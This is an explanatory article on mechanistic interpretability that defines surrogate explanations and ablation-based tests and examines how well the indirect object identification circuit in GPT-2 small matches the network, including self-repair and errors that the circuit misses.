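# What surrogate circuit explanations show about a neural network

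## Surrogate explanations and the claims made from them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. This is difficult because engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down the method that results. Researchers in *mechanistic* interpretability try to recover that method from the network's internals. They record its intermediate values, overwrite some of them to see what changes, and look for a description of the computation that a person can follow.

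A neural network's whole computation is nearly always too large to understand directly, so researchers study a surrogate, a simpler description or model that they use to answer questions about the network. They may keep a few dozen of the network's parts and switch off the rest, compress the network, or swap some of its layers for units that are easier to read. An explanation as complicated as the network itself would be useless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of such explanations, cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts.

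But the claim in a paper's abstract is usually about the network. "This circuit performs the task" is an inference from the surrogate to the network it stands in for, and whether it holds depends on exactly what the researchers claim and how they compared the two. To follow such inferences, the reader needs some vocabulary, a precise definition of a surrogate, and a list of the common tests.

### The parts of a transformer

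Most networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 12 layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in every layer. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for every position it has access to, compares them, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then collects a "value" from each position in proportion to its weight. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's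 vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. People usually call the entries of the intermediate vector neurons.

Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector at a position. They add to it. The running total is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update for one layer as a plain sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

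stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. A researcher can therefore change one term of the sum, let the later layers run as usual, and see what difference it makes.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often track the difference between two logits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". A positive difference means the network gives the correct name,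 "Mary", a higher probability than "John".

A network's activations are the internal values it computes while processing a particular input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

### Three families of surrogate

The oldest of the three families consists of subgraphs. Researchers can draw a network's computation as a graph whose nodes are parts such as heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one part's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph said to account for some behaviour. It cannot run by itself, because its nodes need input from parts outside the circuit. Researchers instead run the whole network and overwrite the activations of every node outside the circuit, which is called a knockout. They treat the resulting output as the circuit's. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a task, which researchers fit to a dataset, from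 circuits for a single prompt.

Another kind of surrogate is the compressed model, which keeps the network's layout but simplifies what happens inside part of it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes this approach in small transformers, using tools like dimensionality reduction, which projects vectors onto a few directions that preserve most of their variation. A person can then plot the simplified version of, say, one attention head.

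The newest family replaces parts of the network with sparse units because single neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of learned directions, called features. It has many more features than the vector has entries, but training penalises it for using more than a few at a time. Researchers then try to describe in words what each feature responds to.

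A transcoder applies the same method to a computation instead of a vector. It is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of features, so that it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, features can contribute to the outputs of their own layer and all later layers. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, and an attribution graph shows how that model's active features influence one another on one prompt.

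### A formal definition

These objects look very different, and it helps to have a single definition that covers them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supplies one. (The title recalls a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found apparent signs of emotion-reading in a dead fish.) On this account, anyone who offers an explanation of a network has made three choices, whether or not they say so:

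- a set of questions about the network, together with a distribution μ that says how much each question counts;
- a class E of admissible explanations, for instance all subgraphs, or all linear classifiers;
- a measure D of the error between the network's true answer to a question and the answer that the surrogate gives.

A question may concern plain behaviour ("what is the output on this input?") or an intervention ("what would the output be if this activation had the value 3?"). The quality of a surrogate e is its average error over the questions:

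L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, surrogate's answer to q)

The best surrogate is the member of E with the smallest L. If even the best one has a large error, the class E was unsuitable. If several quite different members tie for the smallest error, the evidence does not favor any one of them, and the task is not *identifiable*. The paper recommends that researchers then report the whole set of tied explanations instead of only the one their method found.

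A small network in the paper's appendix shows how much depends on the questions. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it. The output Y is 1 if A or B (or both) is 1, and otherwise 0. So Y always equals X, and either A or B alone would be enough to make it so.

The candidate explanations are the four possible circuits, which contain neither internal node, only A, only B, or both. A node outside the circuit is fixed at 0, even if someone tries to intervene on it. The table gives the share of cases in which each circuit's output differs from the network's, where p is the probability that X is 1.

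| Question | neither | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is Y, given X? | p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What is Y if A is forced to 0? | p | p | 0 | 0 |
| What is Y if A is forced to 1? | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| What is Y if B is forced to 0? | p | 0 | p | 0 |
| What is Y if B is forced to 1? | 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |

If the only question is the one in the top row, three circuits have no error, namely A alone, B alone, and A and B together. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but can't decide between A alone and B alone, because the two nodes are interchangeable. Adding the question about forcing A to 1 makes A alone the smallest circuit without error, while adding the question about forcing A to 0 instead makes it B alone. Only the circuit with both nodes has no error on all five questions. If p is one half and the five questions count equally, the average errors are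 0.7 for the empty circuit, 0.2 for each single node and 0 for the pair.

Changing the list of questions changed the explanation that a careful researcher would have published, even though the network stayed the same. Adding questions can only shrink the set of error-free explanations, so it is a general remedy for ties. It is obvious which questions to add in the toy case, but usually not in a real network, because backup routes may be active on some inputs and not on others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the search for the right interventions as an open problem.

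According to the paper, the choice of questions depends on the researcher's purpose, but once someone has fixed the questions, the class of surrogates and the error measure, which surrogate is best is a fact about the network. This is its reply to the objection that the definition makes explanation a matter of taste. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but they would have to do so openly. People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm can also accept the definition, but they need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Having such evidence is called identifiability.

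### How researchers test a surrogate

The simplest test is output agreement, which compares the outputs of the network and the surrogate on the same inputs. One can count how often both rank the same token first, compare a logit difference, or compute the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under the definition above, this test uses only questions from the top row of the table.

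Measuring output agreement for a circuit already involves an intervention, because the researcher has to choose what values to write into the nodes outside the circuit. This overwriting is called ablation, and it has three common versions.

Zero ablation sets the activations to 0. It is easy to do, but 0 is an arbitrary value. If a node always outputs something near 5, later parts of the network may rely on it as a constant. Setting it to 0 would then break things unrelated to the information the node carries. Wang and colleagues found that the method gave noisy results.

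Mean ablation replaces each activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. In the task about Mary and John, every sentence repeats one of the two names. Averaging over these sentences would preserve the information that a name occurs twice, which a circuit for the task should have to compute itself. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that a given position kept its grammatical role.

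Resample ablation replaces a part's activations with its activations on another input, picked at random. These are values the part actually produces, while an average may not be.

The three versions can give the same circuit different scores. In a LessWrong post on how to evaluate circuits, Niels and Iván describe a group of nodes whose output is constant and nonzero on every input for the task. If the circuit leaves out these nodes, it will probably score terribly under zero ablation and excellently under resample ablation. A circuit's score therefore depends on the ablation method, and a score reported without the method means little.

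Ablation can run in two directions. Researchers can knock out the circuit and see how much of the behaviour disappears, or knock out everything else and see how much remains. Barez and colleagues turn these into a necessity score and a sufficiency score:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ normal performance

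They recommend comparing the sufficiency and necessity scores with those of the same number of randomly chosen parts. A part can be fully sufficient without being necessary. In the toy network, if performance means getting Y right when X is 1, node A has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because A alone produces the right Y, and B still produces it when A is removed. Small circuits in real networks seldom score well on both measures, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance.

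Activation patching is closely related to ablation. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the activations of a chosen part with those from a run on a different input, and measure the change in output. Path patching restricts the change to particular edges, so researchers can measure the effect of one head on another without disturbing the rest. People use these methods both to find circuits and to check them, so a circuit may score well partly because a similar test selected its parts.

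Steering tests directions and features. Researchers take a vector that they think represents a concept such as politeness, scale it, add it to the residual stream, and check whether the text becomes more polite as the scale increases. If it does, they have found a way to influence the behaviour. This does not show that the network uses the same direction when it produces polite text without steering, since the added vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut.

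Interchange interventions go further, because they test a hypothesis about intermediate steps. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first adds the first two and holds the result at a certain place in its activations. The test goes like this:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the chosen place now holds 9.
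3. Run the base input again, but copy the activations at the chosen place from the source run.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the predicted output. Unlike output agreement, it can distinguish a network that adds the first two numbers first from one that adds the last two first. It corresponds to using all interchange interventions, equally weighted, as the questions in the formal definition, with an error of 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The accuracy is 1 minus the average error. Forcing A to 1 in the toy network is an interchange intervention, because A takes the value 1 on the input X = 1. Such interventions can therefore distinguish circuits that have the same output agreement. However, a high accuracy for one hypothesis does not rule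 out an equally high accuracy for an incompatible one.

Causal scrubbing similarly tests a hypothesis about a network. The hypothesis implies that certain inputs are equivalent for a given part of the network, so researchers swap that part's activations among those inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still show the behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit, and later work relies heavily on them. M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and F is the average score on the task (Wang and colleagues use the logit difference). C∖K is the circuit with the set of nodes K also knocked out.

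*Faithfulness* is how close the circuit's score is to the network's, and the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. Researchers have since used the word for many other comparisons between surrogates and networks, so it means little unless the reader knows which test it refers to.

*Completeness* means that the circuit contains all the nodes the network uses for the task. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a network has two identical circuits running side by side, as in the toy example, either one alone is perfectly faithful but omits the other. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit C and the network M to behave similarly when the same nodes are knocked out of both, so that the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C. In the toy example, if C is the first of the two circuits and K is all of it, knocking out K leaves the circuit with nothing while the network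 still has its second copy. The resulting large gap reveals the omission. A circuit with 26 nodes has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample.

*Minimality* means that the circuit contains no unnecessary nodes. For each node v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other nodes such that removing v after removing K changes the score substantially, making |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| large. Removing K first eliminates any backups that would hide the importance of v.

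The formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality do not always match what the words mean. Niels and Iván imagine a network in which node A does the task perfectly, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and so cancel each other. Removing only one of the two makes the total wrong. The circuit with all three nodes therefore passes as faithful, complete and minimal, even though A alone also passes and the other two contribute nothing to the task. This happens because the minimality check tests each node separately and doesn't test removing the pair together. Redrawing the graph with the pair as a single node makes the circuit no longer minimal, though the computation has not changed. The completeness formula also gives an odd result, because the circuit made of A and the −1 node counts as incomplete, but removing the −1 node makes it complete.

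These cases are artificial and don't require abandoning the criteria. But they show that "faithful, complete and minimal" describes a circuit's scores under a chosen ablation, on a graph drawn at a chosen level of detail.

### What each level of evidence supports

A scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a way to order the tests by strength. Pearl distinguishes association (do two things go together?), intervention (does changing one change the other?) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, would the outcome have been different?). Evidence from one level does not by itself support claims at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to interpretability. Its running example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request.

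At the level of association, researchers collect prompts, note whether the model refuses each one, and record the activations h at some layer. Then they check whether h helps predict refusal, often by training a simple classifier (a probe). If it does, they can say that refusal is *decodable* from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might carry a different concept that affects both h and the refusal, with h playing no part in the decision.

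Intervention means overwriting h with a chosen value h̃, written do(h := h̃) in Pearl's notation, while the rest of the network runs normally. The resulting refusal rate is then compared with the usual rate. A clear difference supports the claim that intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, since intervening elsewhere might work equally well, or that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

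The counterfactual level concerns a single event. For example, a prompt has jailbroken the model, and researchers have recorded the prompt, the activations and the harmful answer. They then ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse in that case. A well-founded answer supports a claim about that one run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires an additional model of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

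Joshi and colleagues consider this top level very hard to reach. Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps: infer the hidden circumstances behind the observed event, make the change, then work out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed. They argue that activation patching carries out only the second step. That seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. A network is a known computation, so if the prompt and any randomness in the sampling are held fixed, there are no hidden circumstances to infer, and one can rerun the prompt with the change and observe the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the network as a causal model in this way. The objection is much stronger when the claim names a concept, such as "if the model had not recognised the request as harmful", because patching does not determine which change to the activations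 corresponds to that and nothing else.

Reaching the right level is also not enough. In the toy network, the questions "what is Y, given X?" and "what is Y if A is forced to 1?" include a real intervention, but two circuits still answer both without error. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. You can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

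### Six kinds of claim

Researchers draw six kinds of conclusion from surrogates, and each needs different support. The toy network shows how one can be true while another is false. Suppose someone studies the network, finds that the circuit with A alone reproduces every output, and publishes that circuit as the explanation.

- The outputs match. This is true of the published circuit, and output agreement tests it directly for whatever inputs the researchers tried.

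- A part contributes. Node A does affect the output: forcing it to 1 changes Y whenever X is 0. But a researcher who merely set A to 0 would see no change, because B would still carry the signal, and might wrongly conclude that A is idle. A positive result from an intervention is good evidence for this kind of claim, and a negative result from a single intervention is weak evidence against it.

- The steps are the same. Here the surrogate is supposed to reach its output through the same intermediate steps as the network, a property known as mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers usually measure it by disturbing both in the same way and comparing the responses. The published circuit fails. With A forced to 0 it always outputs 0, while the network goes on outputting X.

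- The explanation is unique. It is not, since B alone would have passed the same test. The slip from "a circuit" to "the circuit" takes one word, and justifying it takes a search through the alternatives or a proof that there are none.

- It holds elsewhere. Suppose that on some new kind of input A stops copying X and stays at 0, while B works as before. The network still gets the right answer and the surrogate does not. Such inputs are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those that the researchers used to fit or test the surrogate, and no amount of output agreement on the old inputs would have given warning.

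- Something is absent. A reader of the published circuit would naturally conclude that the network has no second route from X to Y. Surrogates leave things out on purpose, so a gap in the surrogate may or may not be a gap in the network, and the only way to find out is to examine what the researchers discarded. Anyone who hopes to use interpretability as a safety check, and to certify that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users, is relying on a claim of this kind.

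## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and the errors it misses

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit to explain how GPT-2 small predicts the final name in sentences like the earlier example, in which Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to Mary. John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Researchers have examined this circuit more closely than any other in a language model, and harder tests by later teams narrowed the claims it supports.

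Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Both figures compare only the two names. On average the network gave the right name a probability of only 49%, and most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

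### How the circuit works

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads do roughly this, in three steps:

1. **Detecting the repeat.** At the second "John", three *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and write information about its position into the residual stream. Four *induction heads* supply similar information by a longer route. Two *previous-token heads* copy "John" onto the token after it ("went"), and the induction heads then look for the token that followed an earlier "John".
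2. **Turning attention away from the repeated name.** At the final position, where the network predicts the next word, four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) collect this information from the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the heads in the next step, which then attend less to "John".
3. **Copying the other name.** Three *name mover heads* at the final position attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

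The remaining ten heads also act at the final position. Two *negative name movers* also attend to names but lower their logits. Eight *backup name movers* normally do little of the copying but take it over when the name movers are knocked out.

### The original evidence

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits with the one it makes on a sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The team then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input.

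They also checked whether each group does what it is named for. The name movers gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more their output favoured it (the correlation was above 0.81). To test whether these heads copy names in general, they passed names directly through the matrices that determine a head's output. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

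The early heads seem to pass on mainly the position of the repeated name, and much less which name it is. When the team patched in activations that carried the wrong position for the first "John", the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of the drop from patching those heads.

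Under mean ablation, the circuit recovered 87% of the network's average logit difference, falling short by 0.46. It did worse on completeness. The circuit and the network had similar logit differences when the team knocked out random sets of heads or whole groups, but an automated search found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues reported this as a failure and could not interpret most of the sets. They also left every MLP intact. GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads rely on computation that the circuit does not describe.

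### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the backup name movers. They had knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern, with the removal of the name movers lowering a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Someone who tested only the name movers might have concluded that they barely matter.

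This compensation is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure it by comparing a head's direct effect with its ablation effect. The direct effect is the amount that the head's output adds directly to the logit of the correct token. The ablation effect is the change in that logit when researchers replace the head's output and rerun the later layers. If the direct effect is 0.5 but ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

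McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair comes from dropout. Several other mechanisms contribute, and none of them requires the network to keep backup components in case others fail.

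One explanation of self-repair involves the negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these heads on ordinary text and found that it mainly lowers the logit of a word that has appeared before and that earlier layers predict. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave similarly. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

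Rescaling also contributes to self-repair. Before computing the logits, GPT-2 divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect accounts for 30% of self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but its strength varied so much between prompts that they doubted it had a single explanation.

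Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. Instead of deleting a part's signal, they reduce it gradually and track how much a later part contributes to the answer:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal, which is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The terms "own" and γ are constants for each later part. If γ is negative, the later part opposes the signal even in the untouched network, and ablation only removes that opposition. A part that switched on only when the signal failed would show a flat line followed by a rise. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach fitted the straight line, all with a negative γ, which leaves three heads unexplained. In Ahmad and colleagues' larger experiment, on true and false statements in four other models,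 the line predicted results at values of λ that they had not used to fit it, but they note that another smooth curve might do so too.

On either account, a weak ablation effect does not show that a part is unused. Other heads may take over much of a head's work once it is removed, as happens with the name movers, or a head may matter only when something else is missing. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part on every measurement of that part in the otherwise untouched network, including the effect of ablating it alone. To find backups, they compare each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers. With this method, a randomly chosen backup name mover ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that leaves the name movers in place. The method only works if researchers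 already know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is no better than chance.

Rushing and Nanda partly defend circuit research. They argue that finding a circuit only requires separating important parts from unimportant ones, and that a few parts usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. But they accept that repair can be nearly complete on narrow sets of prompts, and the IOI templates are such a set.

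### Scores that change with the ablation method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much the 87% score depended on Wang and colleagues' method of measurement by varying the test while keeping the circuit fixed. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads, so Miller and colleagues tried ablating only the connections that the circuit leaves out. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the network did. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Some scores fell below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

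The circuit's score even depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% if one averages first. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues switched the order, the real circuit's score rose substantially. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average came partly from large misses in opposite directions.

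Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every input, so it belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. For IOI, zero ablation suits a claim about how the network both decides that a name comes next and chooses the name, while mean ablation suits a claim about the choice alone. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task.

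This doesn't justify all of the variation. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages for mean ablation, and using more sentences doesn't change the task. The next section discusses a later study that compared 15,840 settings on the same task.

### Searching for the worst cases

Average scores can hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. To find such prompts, in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 sentences that supplied replacement activations for resample ablation. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. In the worst case, the IOI sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network's top answer was "Tiffany",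 and the circuit's was "them".

That was a hard test, because the replacement activations could come from a sentence with a different place and object. It also compared the whole output distribution, while Wang and colleagues had claimed to explain only the choice between two names. When the place and object were kept the same, the average divergence was 0.59, but the maximum was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In some of the failures, the circuit favoured the wrong name. For example, when a sentence described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to", the network correctly favoured "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favoured "Jacob".

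Many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, though basketballs also appeared often. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not identify those parts. Whatever the cause, the three-step explanation does not account for the pattern, because it gives the object no role. But when they ran the same search on a circuit for completing phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, the circuit's top answer matched the network's even in the ten worst cases.

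### Errors the circuit does not reproduce

In these failures, the network gives the right name and the circuit gives the wrong one. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked at sentences on which the network itself gives the wrong name. A circuit that describes how the network chooses a name should make the same mistakes.

They scored the circuit against the network's choice, whether or not that choice was correct, and calculated two rates. *Correct agreement* is the share of the network's right answers on which the circuit gives the same answer. *Error agreement* is the share of the network's wrong answers on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. Because IOI offers only two candidate names, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the correct name.

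GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test sentences. Zhang and colleagues scored the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues, and circuits from three automated methods, on all of these errors and a sample of the correct answers. The first method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

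| Circuit | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resample ablation | Error agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full network scores 1. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the network's errors, while guessing at random between the two names would reproduce about half. On most of the sentences the network got wrong, the circuit chose the correct name. The automated methods had similar gaps between faithfulness and errors reproduced, even though they aimed to match the network's output distribution on every example, including its mistakes.

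The hand-built circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still miss most of the network's errors because those errors are rare. It matches about 98,620 (99.5%) of the network's 99,116 correct answers and about 134 (15.2%) of its 884 errors, so its overall agreement is about 98.8%. A surrogate that always gave the correct name would reproduce none of the errors but would agree with the network 99.1% of the time, which would make it the better explanation if judged by overall agreement.

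Averaging logit differences has the same weakness. Suppose the network's logit difference is 3.6 on 991 sentences and −0.5 on the other nine, for an average of 3.563. Suppose also that a circuit matches the network on the 991 sentences but scores +0.5 on the nine, so it gets right every sentence the network gets wrong. The circuit's average is 3.572, only about 0.25% higher than the network's.

### When the gap shrinks

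The network often makes errors by a narrow margin, so a small disturbance could change its answer. The gap might therefore reflect the difficulty of the sentences rather than anything specific to errors. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared each error with a correct answer that the network had given by a similar margin. For the hand-built IOI circuit under mean ablation, agreement on correct answers fell only to 94.9%, while agreement on errors was 14.8%. The gap remained for all four circuits under every ablation method they tested.

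On other tasks, close calls explain much more of the gap between correct agreement and error agreement. For a Llama model answering multiple-choice science questions, a small circuit had a correct agreement of 80.0% overall but only 46.7% on the matched questions, which was lower than its error agreement of 54.9%. For a Gemma model on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at several circuit sizes.

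In the Docstring task, a small transformer has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function, and it makes errors on about 35% of the test prompts. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, so it had no deficit on errors. The hand-built Docstring circuit reproduced errors less often than correct answers, with a gap of 41 points under mean ablation and 8 under resample ablation. The gap narrowed mainly because the circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%, so a small gap is a good sign only if the circuit reproduces both errors and correct answers at high rates.

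Zhang and colleagues also tried giving errors more weight when ACDC searched for a circuit. On IOI, this raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because correct answers are so much more common than errors, the loss outweighs the gain. Including more errors in the examples used to find a circuit is not enough either. For Gemma on the harder science questions, errors made up 38% of those examples, but a small circuit reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors.

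### Restoring the missing heads

If the circuit misses errors because it leaves out the parts that cause them, adding those parts should reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched all 144 heads at many token positions for additions that reproduced more errors while preserving correct answers. They added 63 head-position pairs and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Because errors are so rare, the larger circuit reproduced only 137 more errors, while reproducing 106 fewer correct answers.

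Adding almost anything to a circuit might make it more like the network, so the team also tried random additions of the same kind, which gave error agreement of 17% to 41%. The new heads might also have simply pushed every answer towards the subject's name, which is always the wrong answer. But adding a constant to that name's logit, chosen to reduce correct agreement by the same amount, reproduced only 20.4% of errors. The improvement also persisted under resample ablation, where both correct agreement and error agreement rose.

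Zhang and colleagues then traced how the restored heads produce particular mistakes. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly favours "Courtney". The restored heads pass information from the object word, "bone", to the S-inhibition heads, which then steer the name movers away from the subject less effectively. When the team inserted only this changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 recovered errors.

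Zhang and colleagues also left the sentence unchanged but replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object with what "snack" would have supplied. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they repeated the replacement with the output of the S-inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object word therefore acts largely through S-inhibition, though the researchers do not know what about "bone" causes the errors. The word also acts through five heads in the first layer, which change how the network represents the correct name and make it harder for the name movers to retrieve. Changing this representation alone reproduced 35 errors.

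Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found separate evidence that the object matters. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of sentences about "the keys", compared with 7.5% of sentences about seven other objects. They counted any first word other than the correct name as a failure, so their failures are much more common than those of Zhang and colleagues and perhaps of a different kind. A sparse feature labeled "cryptographic keys" was strongly active on the failures and seemed to explain them. But when they removed the feature, accuracy on those sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

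These results partly support the original circuit. Many of the errors pass through the S-inhibition heads and name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, so the circuit correctly included the heads that determine the name but lacked some of their inputs. However, restoring those inputs takes 63 additions to a circuit of 26 heads, and the larger circuit is much harder to understand and still misses a quarter of the errors.

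The original circuit helped predict one kind of failure. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the network finds the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives the gift, and the network gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand why the network fails it.

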